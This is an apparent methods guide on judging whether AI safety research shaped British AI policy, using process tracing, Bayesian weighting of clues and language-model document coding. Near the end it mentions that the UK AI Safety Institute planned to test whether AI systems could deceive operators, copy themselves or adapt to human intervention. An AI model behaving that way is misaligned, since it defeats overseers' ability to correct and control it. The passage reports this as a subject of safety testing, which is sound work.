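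In writing about AI, "loss of control", "alignment" and "existential risk" are too common to identify a source. A rare phrase is better evidence, especially if the investigator searches newspapers, company submissions and older government papers and finds that nobody else had used it. A shared error, such as the wrong number of cranes in the port scenario, is better still, because two writers can both get a fact right without having seen each other's work. Editors of ancient texts use shared mistakes in the same way to work out which manuscripts descend from a common source.

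A paper's structure can survive even when a drafter has rewritten every sentence. If a paper divides the ways of losing control into five types, and the strategy has the same five in the same order, coincidence is unlikely even if the wording differs. Coincidence would be more plausible if both used the three types "misuse, accidents and structural risks", because other authors have used them too.

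A match does not show who copied whom, because the researcher may have borrowed from an early draft that the ministry shared, or both may have used a third document. Earlier versions of each text can help to settle this, as can a record that the researcher sent the unit an unpublished draft. However, Befani treats the sharing of confidential drafts as only moderate evidence of influence, because recipients sometimes ignore them.

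Officials can also borrow researchers' terms but frame AI differently. In 2026, for instance, American officials renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The term is familiar from safety research, but using it doesn't by itself show that they share the researchers' fears. It also matters who approved the text. When a government issues a statement with companies, as Downing Street did in 2023, a company may have written a phrase that officials merely accepted.

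### When silence counts

Jacobs advises checking whether records survive and whether officials had a reason to mention an idea, but this advice doesn't cover what to do when the crucial records are missing. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) proposes three responses.

Evaluators can first ask whether the people in an explanation would have chosen to leave traces of their actions and motives. If the explanation implies that they had good reason to leave a record, the lack of one counts against it. For example, one claim might be that the unit adopted the papers' argument because academic authority would help it win a dispute with the finance ministry. The unit should then have cited the papers in that dispute, so the claim is doubtful if a full set of letters between the two ministries doesn't mention them. Another claim might be that an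 adviser persuaded the minister privately, and that the minister wanted to look independent. Neither had a reason to write it down, so we would expect no record.

Secrecy can similarly make missing records uninformative. British and American freedom-of-information laws both allow officials to withhold some records of internal policy discussion, and a department may withhold the adviser's slides whether they were decisive or useless. If the slides would be missing either way, the investigator learns nothing from their absence, and should say so rather than treat it as a sign that they mattered.

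Their second response is to test the mechanism indirectly, with evidence from outside the case. If nobody will reveal how the strategy unit reacted to the briefing, a researcher could show the same slides to civil servants in another ministry and measure whether their views change. If few of them changed their views, the claim about the unit would be harder to believe. A positive result would show that the slides can persuade officials, but not that they persuaded those in the unit.

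The third is to specify how essential each step in the causal chain is to the claim, which can help make up for weak evidence. In the AI case, the investigator might decide in advance that the claim needs some evidence that a drafter came across the argument, but not evidence of how the adviser first found the papers. Deciding this afterwards would make it too easy to call every undocumented step inessential.

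### Using language models to code documents

A ministry and the people who write to it can produce more text than one person can read. Language models can now do much of the sorting, and recent studies have measured how well they do it. Many report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two coders that is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Another common measure, F1, also has a maximum of 1 and falls when a coder misses relevant items or includes wrong ones.

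Models do well at recognising that a passage concerns a risk. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, a model and human coders agreed on whether a passage acknowledged any risk with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.88. The humans agreed with each other less, at 0.43 to 0.72. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sorted harms in news stories into seven categories, its average F1 was 0.90 against 300 hand-labelled harms.

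An investigator could apply such a scheme to official documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 for how fully they covered each of 24 risks. The investigator could use the scores to find when loss of control entered a government's documents, but they cover only one part of a frame. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) offers a method for extracting causal claims, which are another part. The investigator would still have to code the responsible party and the remedy.

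Models are less reliable at choosing and interpreting evidence. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), one model set-up found 56% of the excerpts that human analysts had chosen and another found 29%. Of the second set-up's "excerpts", 27% were summaries, not quotations. Invented quotations are avoidable, at least on a small scale. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) took a sample of 21 model quotations and traced them all word for word to the original data. But models can also misinterpret genuine quotations. The model in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026) sometimes picked the same quotations as the human researchers but often overgeneralised their meaning. In the strategy unit's case, a model could misreport an official's worry about one faulty system as a belief that AI will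 escape human control.

Tracking staff moves may be the easiest task to give to an AI model. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, gave models and trained human coders the same online profiles of 197 Chinese officials. The best model's F1 was 7.7 percentage points higher than the humans', mainly because it missed fewer jobs, and it cost about $0.13 per official, compared with $6.25 for the humans. Zhu and colleagues list confused identities, wrong institutions and wrong dates as common errors in such work. Wrong dates matter more here than in most research, because they can make an adviser who joined the ministry after a draft changed appear to have joined before.

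Models can also build the timeline. *TimelineAgent* (Min, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds relevant sentences, identifies and dates the events in them, removes events that don't qualify and merges duplicate reports. In tests that partly covered what followed from political pledges, it outperformed the existing methods it was compared with. An investigator has to read the system's instructions, because its rules can introduce errors. In timelines about a particular person or organisation, it treats a future event introduced by "will" as a fact. A sentence such as "the ministry will publish its strategy in June" would then produce an entry for June even if the ministry missed the deadline.

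Small coding errors can lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with different models and prompts. Even the leading models produced incorrect conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and a handful of reworded prompts could make almost anything look statistically significant. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but even highly accurate ones were still at risk in the study. Human labels gave important protection against false positives. An investigator should therefore settle on a prompt before seeing the results, try several other wordings, and report how much the timeline changes. Agreement with human coders is not enough, because the humans may share a mistake. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) addresses this problem by having experts judge human and model coding without knowing which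 is which.

It also helps to keep the passage each label is based on, as the tool in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) does. Its counts of how often a topic came up matched the human counts exactly in 83–87% of 23 interview transcripts and were otherwise off by one, and a reader can look up each disagreement. In a study of a single case, the conclusion can depend on one mention, so a person should read every passage used to date a change in how officials frame AI risk.

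A language model can't replace the colleague who hasn't read the research, because its training data may well include the papers or discussions of them. It is more useful for checking whether a supposedly rare phrase was rare, by searching more material than anyone could read, such as ten years of newspapers and consultation responses.

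## Weighing the evidence with probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much a clue should change an investigator's confidence in a claim. The investigator has to estimate how probable the clue would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. Befani's figures for matching text are estimates of this kind. Bayes' rule combines them with how plausible the claim was before the clue was found.

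### What one clue is worth

Suppose an investigator starts by giving a probability of 0.2, called the prior, to the claim that the three safety papers helped change how the strategy unit framed AI risk. The clue is a summer draft, written between the adviser's briefing in May and the chatbot's release in September, that already treats loss of control as a danger. The investigator puts the chance of such a draft at 0.1 if the claim is false and at only 0.6 if it is true, because the unit might have taken longer to act on the briefing.

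Dividing 0.6 by 0.1 gives a likelihood ratio of 6, which means that the draft is six times more probable if the papers helped than if they did not. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 6 gives 1.5, or three to two, which is a probability of 0.6. This is the posterior, the probability of the claim after the investigator takes the draft into account.

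If a proper search of the unit's files turns up no such draft, the investigator uses the probability that it would be absent, which is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 0.44, which lowers the odds to 0.11 and gives a posterior probability of 0.1.

The same calculation can be done in whole numbers, using 100 hypothetical ministries in this position. The papers helped in 20 of them, and 12 of those have a summer draft on loss of control. The papers did not help in the other 80, but 8 of those have such a draft anyway. So 20 ministries have the draft, and the papers helped in 12 of them, or 60%. Of the 80 without the draft, the papers helped in 8, or 10%.

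People often confuse the chance of finding a clue if a claim is false with the chance that the claim is false once the clue is found. Here, the chance of finding the draft if the papers did not help is 0.1. After finding it, the investigator should still think there is a 0.4 chance that the papers did not help, because the prior probability that they helped was low.

The quality of the search also affects the result. If half of the unit's drafts from that summer are missing, and their loss had nothing to do with what they said, the chance of finding the draft falls to 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. Finding it would be as convincing as before, because the ratio is still 6. Failing to find it would lower the probability of the claim only from 0.2 to about 0.16.

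The prior is harder to defend than the arithmetic. After seeing the same draft, a sceptic who started at 0.05 should end at 0.24, and someone who started at 0.5 should end at 0.86. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, suggest that investigators could choose a prior that reflects what they already know and explain it, give every hypothesis the same prior, or repeat the analysis with several priors. They could also report only the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors. This suits disputes about AI safety research, since a funder and a sceptic may never agree on a prior but could agree that the draft counts in favour of the claim.

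### The four tests as pairs of probabilities

Each of Van Evera's four tests corresponds to a pair of probabilities. In the table below, the figures for the first three tests are Befani's, and those for the doubly decisive test are illustrative. The hoop test is whether a report and the strategy it may have influenced broadly agree, the smoking gun is a large amount of identical text, and the straw in the wind is the sharing of confidential drafts. The last two columns assume a prior of 0.2.

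| Test | Chance of the clue if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent | Posterior if found | Posterior if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Straw in the wind | 0.70 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

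A good hoop test has a very small likelihood ratio when the clue is absent, and a good smoking gun test has a large likelihood ratio when the clue is present. Even a doubly decisive test leaves some doubt, because only a probability of exactly 0 or 1 would remove it, and nobody can be that sure how a ministry behaves.

Researchers use the test names inconsistently. Andrew Bennett once illustrated a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of 4, which makes it weaker than Befani's straw in the wind. Fairfield and Charman think the names are unnecessary because evidence differs in strength and not in kind. The names are still useful for planning, as a reminder to look for hoop-test evidence as well as smoking guns.

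### Comparing named rivals

The figure of 0.1 for the summer draft depends on which alternative explanation is considered, because the claim about the papers could be false in many ways. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. Finding the glove there is fairly probable even if A is innocent when the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, but improbable when the only other suspect is a stranger. The probability of finding the glove if A is innocent therefore has no clear value until someone names the other suspects.

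There are at least two other possible explanations for the strategy unit's change of view. An executive might have persuaded the unit by telephone in April without drawing on the papers, or the chatbot might have alarmed officials in September without any influence from the papers or the executive. Suppose the investigator words the three explanations so that only one can be true, and assumes for now that there are no others.

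| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a summer draft on loss of control | Posterior if found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The papers helped | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The executive, without the papers | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| The chatbot alone | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The average of 0.19 and 0.01 is 0.1, so the probability that the papers helped rises to 0.6 as before. But the draft almost rules out the chatbot explanation and hardly affects the executive explanation, whose probability falls from 0.4 to 0.38. The next step should therefore be to find out what the executive said in April, which an investigator who compared the claim only with its negation would not have noticed.

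Each explanation also needs its own prior. When Bennett applied Bayes' rule to Tannenwald's research on why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again, he said three explanations seemed equally plausible at first glance: deterrence, a lack of military usefulness, and a taboo. He then gave the taboo a prior of 0.4 and the other two a combined 0.6. Fairfield and Charman point out that three equally plausible explanations would each have a prior of one third. They add that an investigator who thinks of a new explanation halfway through has to start again with new priors.

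For testimony, they recommend treating the fact that a person said something as the evidence, rather than the content of the statement. Their example is a presidential adviser who tells a researcher that Congress agreed to a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. If that is what happened, the adviser has little reason to hide it. If the president's chief of staff instead bribed members of Congress, the adviser has an obvious reason to tell the same story. The researcher cannot first decide how reliable the adviser is and then use the statement to choose between the explanations, because the adviser's reliability depends on which explanation is true.

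The adviser who briefed the strategy unit might say that the briefing changed the unit's mind. The investigator might put the probability of hearing this at 0.9 if it did and 0.6 if it didn't. The ratio is only 1.5, so the statement would raise the probability of the claim from 0.2 to about 0.27.

### Decibels

Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence on a logarithmic scale, which they borrow from the statistician I. J. Good and describe by analogy with sound:

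> weight of evidence in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

The summer draft's ratio of 6 is about 7.8 decibels. The investigator adds decibels instead of multiplying ratios. The prior odds of 0.25 are −6.0 decibels, and adding 7.8 gives 1.8, which corresponds to posterior odds of 1.5. A clue that counts against the claim has a negative weight, such as about −3.5 decibels for the absence of the draft.

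According to Good, one decibel, the difference between even odds and odds of five to four, was the smallest change in confidence that people could reliably put a number on. In acoustics, a change of about 3 decibels is just noticeable, and a sound that is 10 decibels stronger seems about twice as loud. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, for evidence that strongly favours one explanation over another. On this scale, the summer draft is easily noticeable but far from decisive. Passing 30 decibels would take four independent clues of the same weight.

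They use the decibel scale because human senses respond to proportional changes, so people should find it easier to judge whether one clue is ten times as strong as another than to choose between probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. This seems right, but no instrument can show whether a document deserves 10 decibels or 20, the way a sound meter can for loudness.

Fairfield and Charman tried the method on Fairfield's study of the 2005 Chilean tax reform, which removed a subsidy. Fairfield had attributed the reform to the president's appeal to fairness. The governing coalition had considered removing the subsidy several times before and had given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this clue to be worth 30 decibels against the rival explanation that Chile's stable institutions encourage parties to cooperate, because the institutions had not changed and so should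 have produced agreement earlier. They judged the same clue to be worth only 3 decibels against another rival explanation, that the right's wealthy supporters now owned fewer of the shares that qualified for the subsidy.

A finance ministry official and the former president both told Fairfield that the appeal to fairness had left the right unable to refuse the reform. She and Charman treated the two statements as one clue, because the two men had probably discussed the reform and shared an analysis of it. They gave the clue a weight of 10 decibels against each of these two rival explanations. Members of the government might have given this account even if it were false, because it flattered the government, but Fairfield considered the two men well informed and sincere.

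Fairfield and Charman explain how they chose their numbers in an appendix that works through all six of the study's clues. They first estimated how probable each clue was under the explanation that fitted it best, which gave figures between 3% and 60%. They then judged how strongly, in decibels, the clue supported that explanation over each rival, and calculated the remaining probabilities from these judgments. Some were around one in 100,000. Nobody could estimate such a small probability directly, so these figures are only as reliable as the decibel judgments used to calculate them.

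They also imagined a hostile reader who starts 50 decibels against the fairness appeal, a prior of about three in a million. They concluded that a sceptic would need a prior about that extreme to remain unconvinced, or would have to think the clues much weaker than they did. Presenting a result this way is useful because sceptics can see what they would have to believe to reject it. It worked well here partly because Fairfield had chosen a clear case with a few strong pieces of evidence. The evidence found so far for the claim about the strategy unit is not close to 30 decibels.

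### Counting the same clue twice

Suppose the investigator finds a second clue, such as a drafter's notebook that sets out the papers' argument in her own words, with the same probabilities as the summer draft, 0.6 and 0.1. If the two clues are independent, the odds rise from 1.5 to 9 and the posterior from 0.6 to 0.9. A July memo that merely describes the draft would not raise them, because anyone who has seen the draft would expect the memo to say what it does, whether or not the papers had any influence. Its ratio is 1, so the posterior stays at 0.6. An investigator who multiplied the odds by 6 again would count the draft twice and report 0.9.

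This error comes from treating a repetition as a new fact, not from Bayes' rule. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, show that entering the same fact a second time leaves the posterior unchanged, because "X and X" is logically the same as "X". To avoid the error, the investigator has to estimate the probability of each new clue given both the explanation and the clues already counted.

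Many pairs of clues partly repeat each other. Suppose the second clue is an email in which a drafter mentions the briefing. Once the investigator has seen the summer draft, the email might have a probability of 0.8 if the papers helped and 0.4 if they did not. The ratio is 2, which raises the probability that the papers helped from 0.6 to 0.75.

Clues can depend on each other even if neither caused the other. Fairfield and Charman describe someone who draws two marbles from an urn of two red marbles and one black, without looking at the first. If the second turns out to be black, the first must have been red, although the second draw could not have affected the first. Similarly, an interview in December cannot have caused a newspaper article from the previous May, but someone who has heard the interview will be less surprised by the article, because the interviewee may have got the story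 from the article.

Two clues may also be independent under one explanation and dependent under another. Befani gives the example of an organisation's employees, who might coordinate their answers to an evaluator if a flattering claim is false but not bother if it is true. Suppose two officials each have a 0.6 chance of crediting the papers if the papers helped and a 0.1 chance if they did not. The first official's statement raises the probability that the papers helped from 0.2 to 0.6. But if they did not help, the first statement suggests that the two officials have agreed on a story, so the chance that the second will repeat it might be 0.8. The second statement is then slightly less likely if the papers helped (0.6) than if they did not (0.8), so it lowers the probability that they helped to 0.53.

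The order in which the investigator considers the clues should not change the final result. Fairfield and Charman use this as a check, because if a different order gives a different answer, some estimate is wrong. Befani has found that estimating the probability of each clue given all the others is mostly impractical in real evaluations, partly because evaluators struggle to stay consistent when the order changes. She prefers to multiply the probabilities of clues that are clearly independent and to treat the rest as one package with a single pair of probabilities. In the strategy unit's case, the investigator could treat the summer draft, the July memo and the drafter's email as one package and ask how likely all three would be under each explanation.

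Befani also shows that weak clues can add up quickly. Ten independent clues raise a prior of 0.5 to more than 0.98 if each has a 0.6 chance of appearing when the research had influence and a 0.4 chance when it did not. She thinks people usually underestimate this effect. But the result is very sensitive to the second probability. If it is really 0.5, the ten clues raise the prior only to 0.86, and if it is 0.6, they don't change it at all. Fairfield and Charman note that natural scientists trust many noisy readings to add up to a signal only if they understand the sources of error well, which is rare in qualitative research. Ten friendly remarks from people who attended the same briefing are therefore not enough to make the claim almost certain.

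### Contribution tracing in Ghana and Uganda

Contribution tracing applies this reasoning to evaluation. It grew out of an evaluation that Stedman-Bryce (2013) did for the charity Oxfam, using process tracing to assess the Universal Health Care Campaign, an effort to influence health policy in Ghana. In a report for EBA (2021), a Swedish committee that evaluates foreign aid, Befani recalled that this was the first use of process tracing in development evaluation she knew of. Stedman-Bryce let her rework the evaluation to see how it would look with explicit probabilities.

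*Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (2016) sets out a method called contribution tracing. Befani and Stedman-Bryce complained that existing methods told evaluators to examine a contribution claim without explaining what data to collect or how to judge how strongly the data supported the claim. In contribution tracing, evaluators state a precise claim and work out what evidence would strengthen or weaken it. For each item of evidence, they estimate the probability of finding it if the claim is true and the probability of finding it if the claim is false, then update their confidence in the claim. The method also includes a symbolic "contribution trial" to help evaluators weigh the case for and against the claim.

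In a campaign like Ghana's, the two probabilities can separate clues that look equally impressive. If a minister starts to promise health care for all, the promise might have a probability of 0.8 if the campaign persuaded him and 0.6 if he was only seeking votes. If his ministry adopts an unusual calculation that only the campaign had published, the figures might be 0.3 and 0.02. The promise would be the more prominent success, but its ratio is 1.3, compared with 15 for the calculation. (These numbers are illustrations, not findings about Ghana.)

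Befani and Stedman-Bryce reworked a finished evaluation, so the Ghana case could show how to weigh evidence but not whether the method helps evaluators decide what evidence to collect. It was also not an independent check of the original findings, because one of them had written the original evaluation.

The second evaluation is closer to the question of AI safety research because it examined whether people who had done research influenced a decision. In October 2014 the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority approved doubling the amount that local communities receive from each permit to see mountain gorillas, from $5 to $10. The Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, a network that had studied the area around Bwindi Impenetrable National Park, considered this one of its successes. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation in London,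 examined the claim and reported in *Influencing policy change in Uganda* that the network appeared to have accelerated and shaped the decision.

The evaluators began with two simple and very different hypotheses about whether the network had influenced the decision, and refined or rejected them as evidence came in. Befani, who advised them, describes their findings in IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017). The network's research worried the authority because it linked illegal activities in the park to local people's discontent about how the authority shared its revenue. But communities were already pressing for more money, especially because the authority had just raised the price of a permit, and one member of the network also belonged to the authority. The research was therefore part of a causal package that included public pressure and the network's member inside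 the authority.

Befani explains that the evaluators were not very confident in some parts of the claim, because they could not speak to people who might have given them stronger evidence, and that this made them less confident in the claim as a whole. One doubtful link lowers confidence in the whole claim, as it does in the chain from a paper to a speech. If the weakest link were whether the authority's worry had affected the board's decision, another interview about that decision would help more than further proof of what the research said.

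Estimating each link separately prevents evaluators from letting strong evidence for one link make up for weak evidence for another. However, an internal team at IIED carried out the evaluation, and IIED published it as an output of the wider Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, so careful outsiders might have chosen different numbers.

Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016) used the Ugandan work in *Clearing the fog* to argue that evaluators of policy influence should ask whether a clearly defined process of change took place, rather than try to measure a net effect. Others have since applied contribution tracing directly to the use of research. *Using contribution analysis to measure the use* (2024) treats a research project as the intervention and use of its evidence as the outcome, and the evaluators assign two sets of probabilities to each item of proof.

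The evaluator Rick Davies recommended Befani and Stedman-Bryce's article for its systematic and transparent way of assessing evidence, but he found their three-day training hard going. He worried that readers who could not follow the method would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. He also asked what happens to contribution claims that the evidence does not support. If evaluators publish only the claims that the evidence supports, readers will overestimate how often research influences policy, even if each posterior is carefully calculated.

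### The dispute over the numbers

Zaks, who had proposed the four types of relation between rival explanations, published a critique of Bayesian process tracing in 2020. She argued that researchers have no reliable way to choose the probabilities, that exact figures make guesses look like measurements, and that the method has trouble with explanations that can be true together. She concluded that, as researchers then practised it, the method introduced more bias than it removed. She also questioned whether it was worth the time needed to learn it.

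Fairfield and Charman had already conceded much of this in 2017. They wrote that a physicist can calculate how often an instrument will give a certain reading, but social scientists have no clear procedure for turning an interview into a probability, and using numbers may only disguise the vagueness of words. They thought that using a range of probabilities would only move the arbitrariness elsewhere. In their experience, a day or two of workshops was not enough training, and students' reasoning could get worse before it improved. Their appendix on one Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that case and three others.

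In their reply to Zaks, Bennett and colleagues were much more positive about what the method could do. They proposed rewriting overlapping explanations as mutually exclusive hypotheses, such as "research alone", "event alone" and "event read through research". In a supplement, they added that Bayes' rule follows directly from the basic rules of probability and holds for any hypotheses, exclusive or not.

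They are right about the mathematics, but an investigator can still misread the results. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the papers influenced the unit and a 0.6 probability that the executive did. These figures are consistent because both may have influenced it. But dividing one by the other doesn't show which explanation is better, and neither figure gives the probability that the unit needed both.

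Rewriting the hypotheses avoids this confusion, but hypotheses that share a cause can still be hard to tell apart. Fairfield and Charman admit that it is difficult to say exactly how an outcome due "predominantly" to one motive differs from one due "mostly" to it. If no document is more likely under one such hypothesis than under the other, the final odds between them depend only on the priors.

In her rejoinder, Zaks added a clue to a murder example that Bennett and his colleagues had used. The suspects are Adam and Bertrand, and the clue is that Adam's car was near the scene. She gave this a probability of 0.65 if Adam was the only killer, depending on such things as how careless he was and how often he visited the neighbourhood. She found the probability much harder to estimate if Bertrand was the killer, because Bertrand's guilt has nothing to do with where Adam parks. She chose 0.1,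 which makes the clue 6.5 times as likely if Adam did it than if Bertrand did. If Adam's car is in that neighbourhood on three nights out of ten, the second probability becomes 0.3 and the ratio falls to about 2.2.

Most of the evidence about AI policy has the same problem. The theory that an executive persuaded the unit does not predict how often civil servants repeat phrases from safety papers for unrelated reasons, so the investigator has to find that out separately. Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the problem, because calling Adam's car strong evidence still assumes that it was seldom there on other nights, just as calling a shared phrase a smoking gun assumes that the phrase is rare. Putting a number on the assumption at least lets a critic dispute it.

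Zaks's objection to false precision is more damaging. Reporting a posterior of 0.63 for the strategy unit would imply that the investigator could distinguish it from 0.58, which nobody can. It is also difficult to check whether investigators who use the method are well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the claims they rate at 0.6 are true. The check requires knowing what persuaded a ministry, and nobody may ever learn that for certain.

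The calculation can still help people find out why they disagree. Fairfield and Charman expect little benefit from it when all the evidence clearly favours one explanation, or when all of it is weak. They expect it to be more useful when two scholars have reached different conclusions, because it shows whether they started from different priors, trust a witness to different degrees, or disagree about how surprising a document is. A funder and a sceptic who both accept that the summer draft has a ratio of about 6 can stop arguing about the draft and discuss their priors.

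### Using the numbers without trusting them too much

An investigator can replace each number with a range and calculate the result at both ends. For the summer draft, the chance of finding it might be from 0.4 to 0.7 if the claim is true, and from 0.05 to 0.2 if the claim is false. The ratio is then between 2 and 14, and the posterior between 0.33 and 0.78. If the prior could also be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the posterior runs from 0.18 to 0.86. On this evidence alone, the investigator should say that the draft supports the claim but doesn't establish it. Fairfield and Charman are right that the ends of a range are also guesses, but readers are less likely to mistake a wide range for a measurement than a single number.

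Befani lets evaluators start with words such as "highly confident", convert them into probability ranges, and convert the result back into words. For a large amount of identical text, she keeps the probability of finding it if there was influence at 0.5. If an evaluator is "highly confident" that the text would not appear without influence, the probability of finding it without influence is 0.05 to 0.15. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of influence is between 0.77 and 0.91. She describes this as between cautious and high confidence, and a careful evaluator would report cautious confidence.

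Two people should also each choose the probabilities before seeing the other's. It helps if one of them has no stake in the research. Experts on eliciting judgments disagree about what should happen next. Befani lists Cooke's method, which combines the estimates mathematically without discussion; the Sheffield method, in which the experts discuss them freely; and the Delphi method, which allows limited exchanges. For a single case, discussion seems more useful than an average. If one person puts the chance of the summer draft without the research's influence at 0.1 and the other puts it at 0.3, the second may know that newspapers were full of stories about losing control of AI that spring. The investigator can check that, whereas an average of 0.2 would hide it.

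Befani also recommends suspicion when an evaluator assigns low probabilities throughout to the evidence for a favoured claim, because this pattern can be a sign of bias. If a clue is unlikely when the claim is false, finding it looks impressive, and if it is also unlikely when the claim is true, its absence is easy to excuse. For example, an investigator might give the port scenario a 0.05 chance of appearing in the drafts if there was influence and a 0.001 chance if there was not. Finding the scenario would then greatly strengthen the claim of influence, while not finding it would barely weaken the claim.

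Finally, the investigator should report which input would reverse the verdict. With the summer draft, the claim has a probability of 0.6. That would fall to 0.5 or below if the prior were 0.14 or less, if the chance of the draft with influence were 0.4 or less, or if the chance without influence were 0.15 or more. The last is the smallest change, from 0.1 to 0.15, and the easiest to investigate. The investigator could check what similar units in other ministries were writing that summer, particularly those the adviser had not briefed. If three out of twenty had begun to write about loss of control anyway, the draft would no longer make the claim more likely than not. The same method applies to the real British documents, where the investigator has to choose the numbers without knowing the answer.

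## A worked case: Britain, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 the British government mentioned extreme risks from AI in a few lines of a long strategy paper. In 2023 its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech that raised the possibility of human extinction. The claim to test is that conceptual safety work was a necessary part of why the government came to speak of existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of extinction or of some other permanent catastrophe. In a sharper form, it reads:

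> Between September 2021 and November 2023, Britain's prime minister and technology ministry came to present AI as a possible threat to human existence. Existing writing on how advanced AI could escape human control was a necessary part of what led them to do so. The ideas reached them through civil servants and advisers who knew the writing, or through company heads who had learned of the danger from it.

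"Necessary" is used here in Mackie's sense, so a different package of causes might have had the same result without the writing. Because this claim covers a whole body of writing rather than three named papers, it is easier to satisfy and harder to refute than the claim about the strategy unit.

The test demonstrates the method on public documents and can't establish why British policy changed. Commentators have described the change, but no published study seems to test rival explanations of it against internal drafts and interviews.

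### The timeline

In September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT's release, the Office for AI published the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). Most of it was about skills, investment and business use of AI, but in a short passage near the end, the government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and it is non-aligned if its goals conflict with ours. In an earlier passage, the government acknowledged that AGI might seem like science fiction, but wrote that concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

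For support, the drafters cited in footnotes a 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", and *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of advanced AI. The strategy proposed modest remedies. Civil servants would assess long-term risks and work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers to prevent catastrophic ones, but the government's first concern remained the AI that already existed.

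The government's interest in the subject cannot have begun with ChatGPT or with anything company heads told Sunak in 2023, because the 2021 passage predates both. An evaluator still has to explain how a subject given a few lines in a strategy of more than sixty pages became a cause for the prime minister.

On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the UK technology ministry published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new law. A box about a planned risk-monitoring team gave "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" as an example of dangers that are improbable but would be very harmful. The phrase does not appear in the foreword by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, or among the hypothetical harms near the start, such as deepfake pornography, biased lending and phishing. Ministers sign forewords and civil servants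 usually write the boxes, so officials may have taken this danger more seriously than Donelan did.

The online text of the white paper dates from August 2023, so an investigator has to check that nobody added the phrase after the events of that summer. The correction slip lists changes only to the consultation questions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge also quoted the phrase when it welcomed the white paper, and said it looked forward to advising the government on the new team.

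In April the government announced a taskforce on advanced AI. On 13 May, LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported that Russell, who had advised Downing Street, had complained to *The Times* that ministers favoured a light touch although civil servants had warned that AI could create an existential threat.

Eleven days later Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to their joint statement (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". On 30 May all three CEOs signed a one-sentence statement that "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's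 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). CNN (2023) reported that David Krueger, an AI professor at Cambridge, had first proposed the statement.

Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford discussed the statement on television on 5 June. He explained existential risk as what might happen "once we effectively create a new species, an intelligence that is greater than humans" (*Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, The Irish Times, 2023). That month Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

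In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could help people build chemical and biological weapons, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then quoted the whole extinction statement, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He proposed a government institute to test AI models and an international panel of experts, and said that for now the government would not rush to regulate.

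The UK government published that institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in November 2023. In the foreword, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". One of the four areas the institute planned to test was loss of control, including whether AI systems could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

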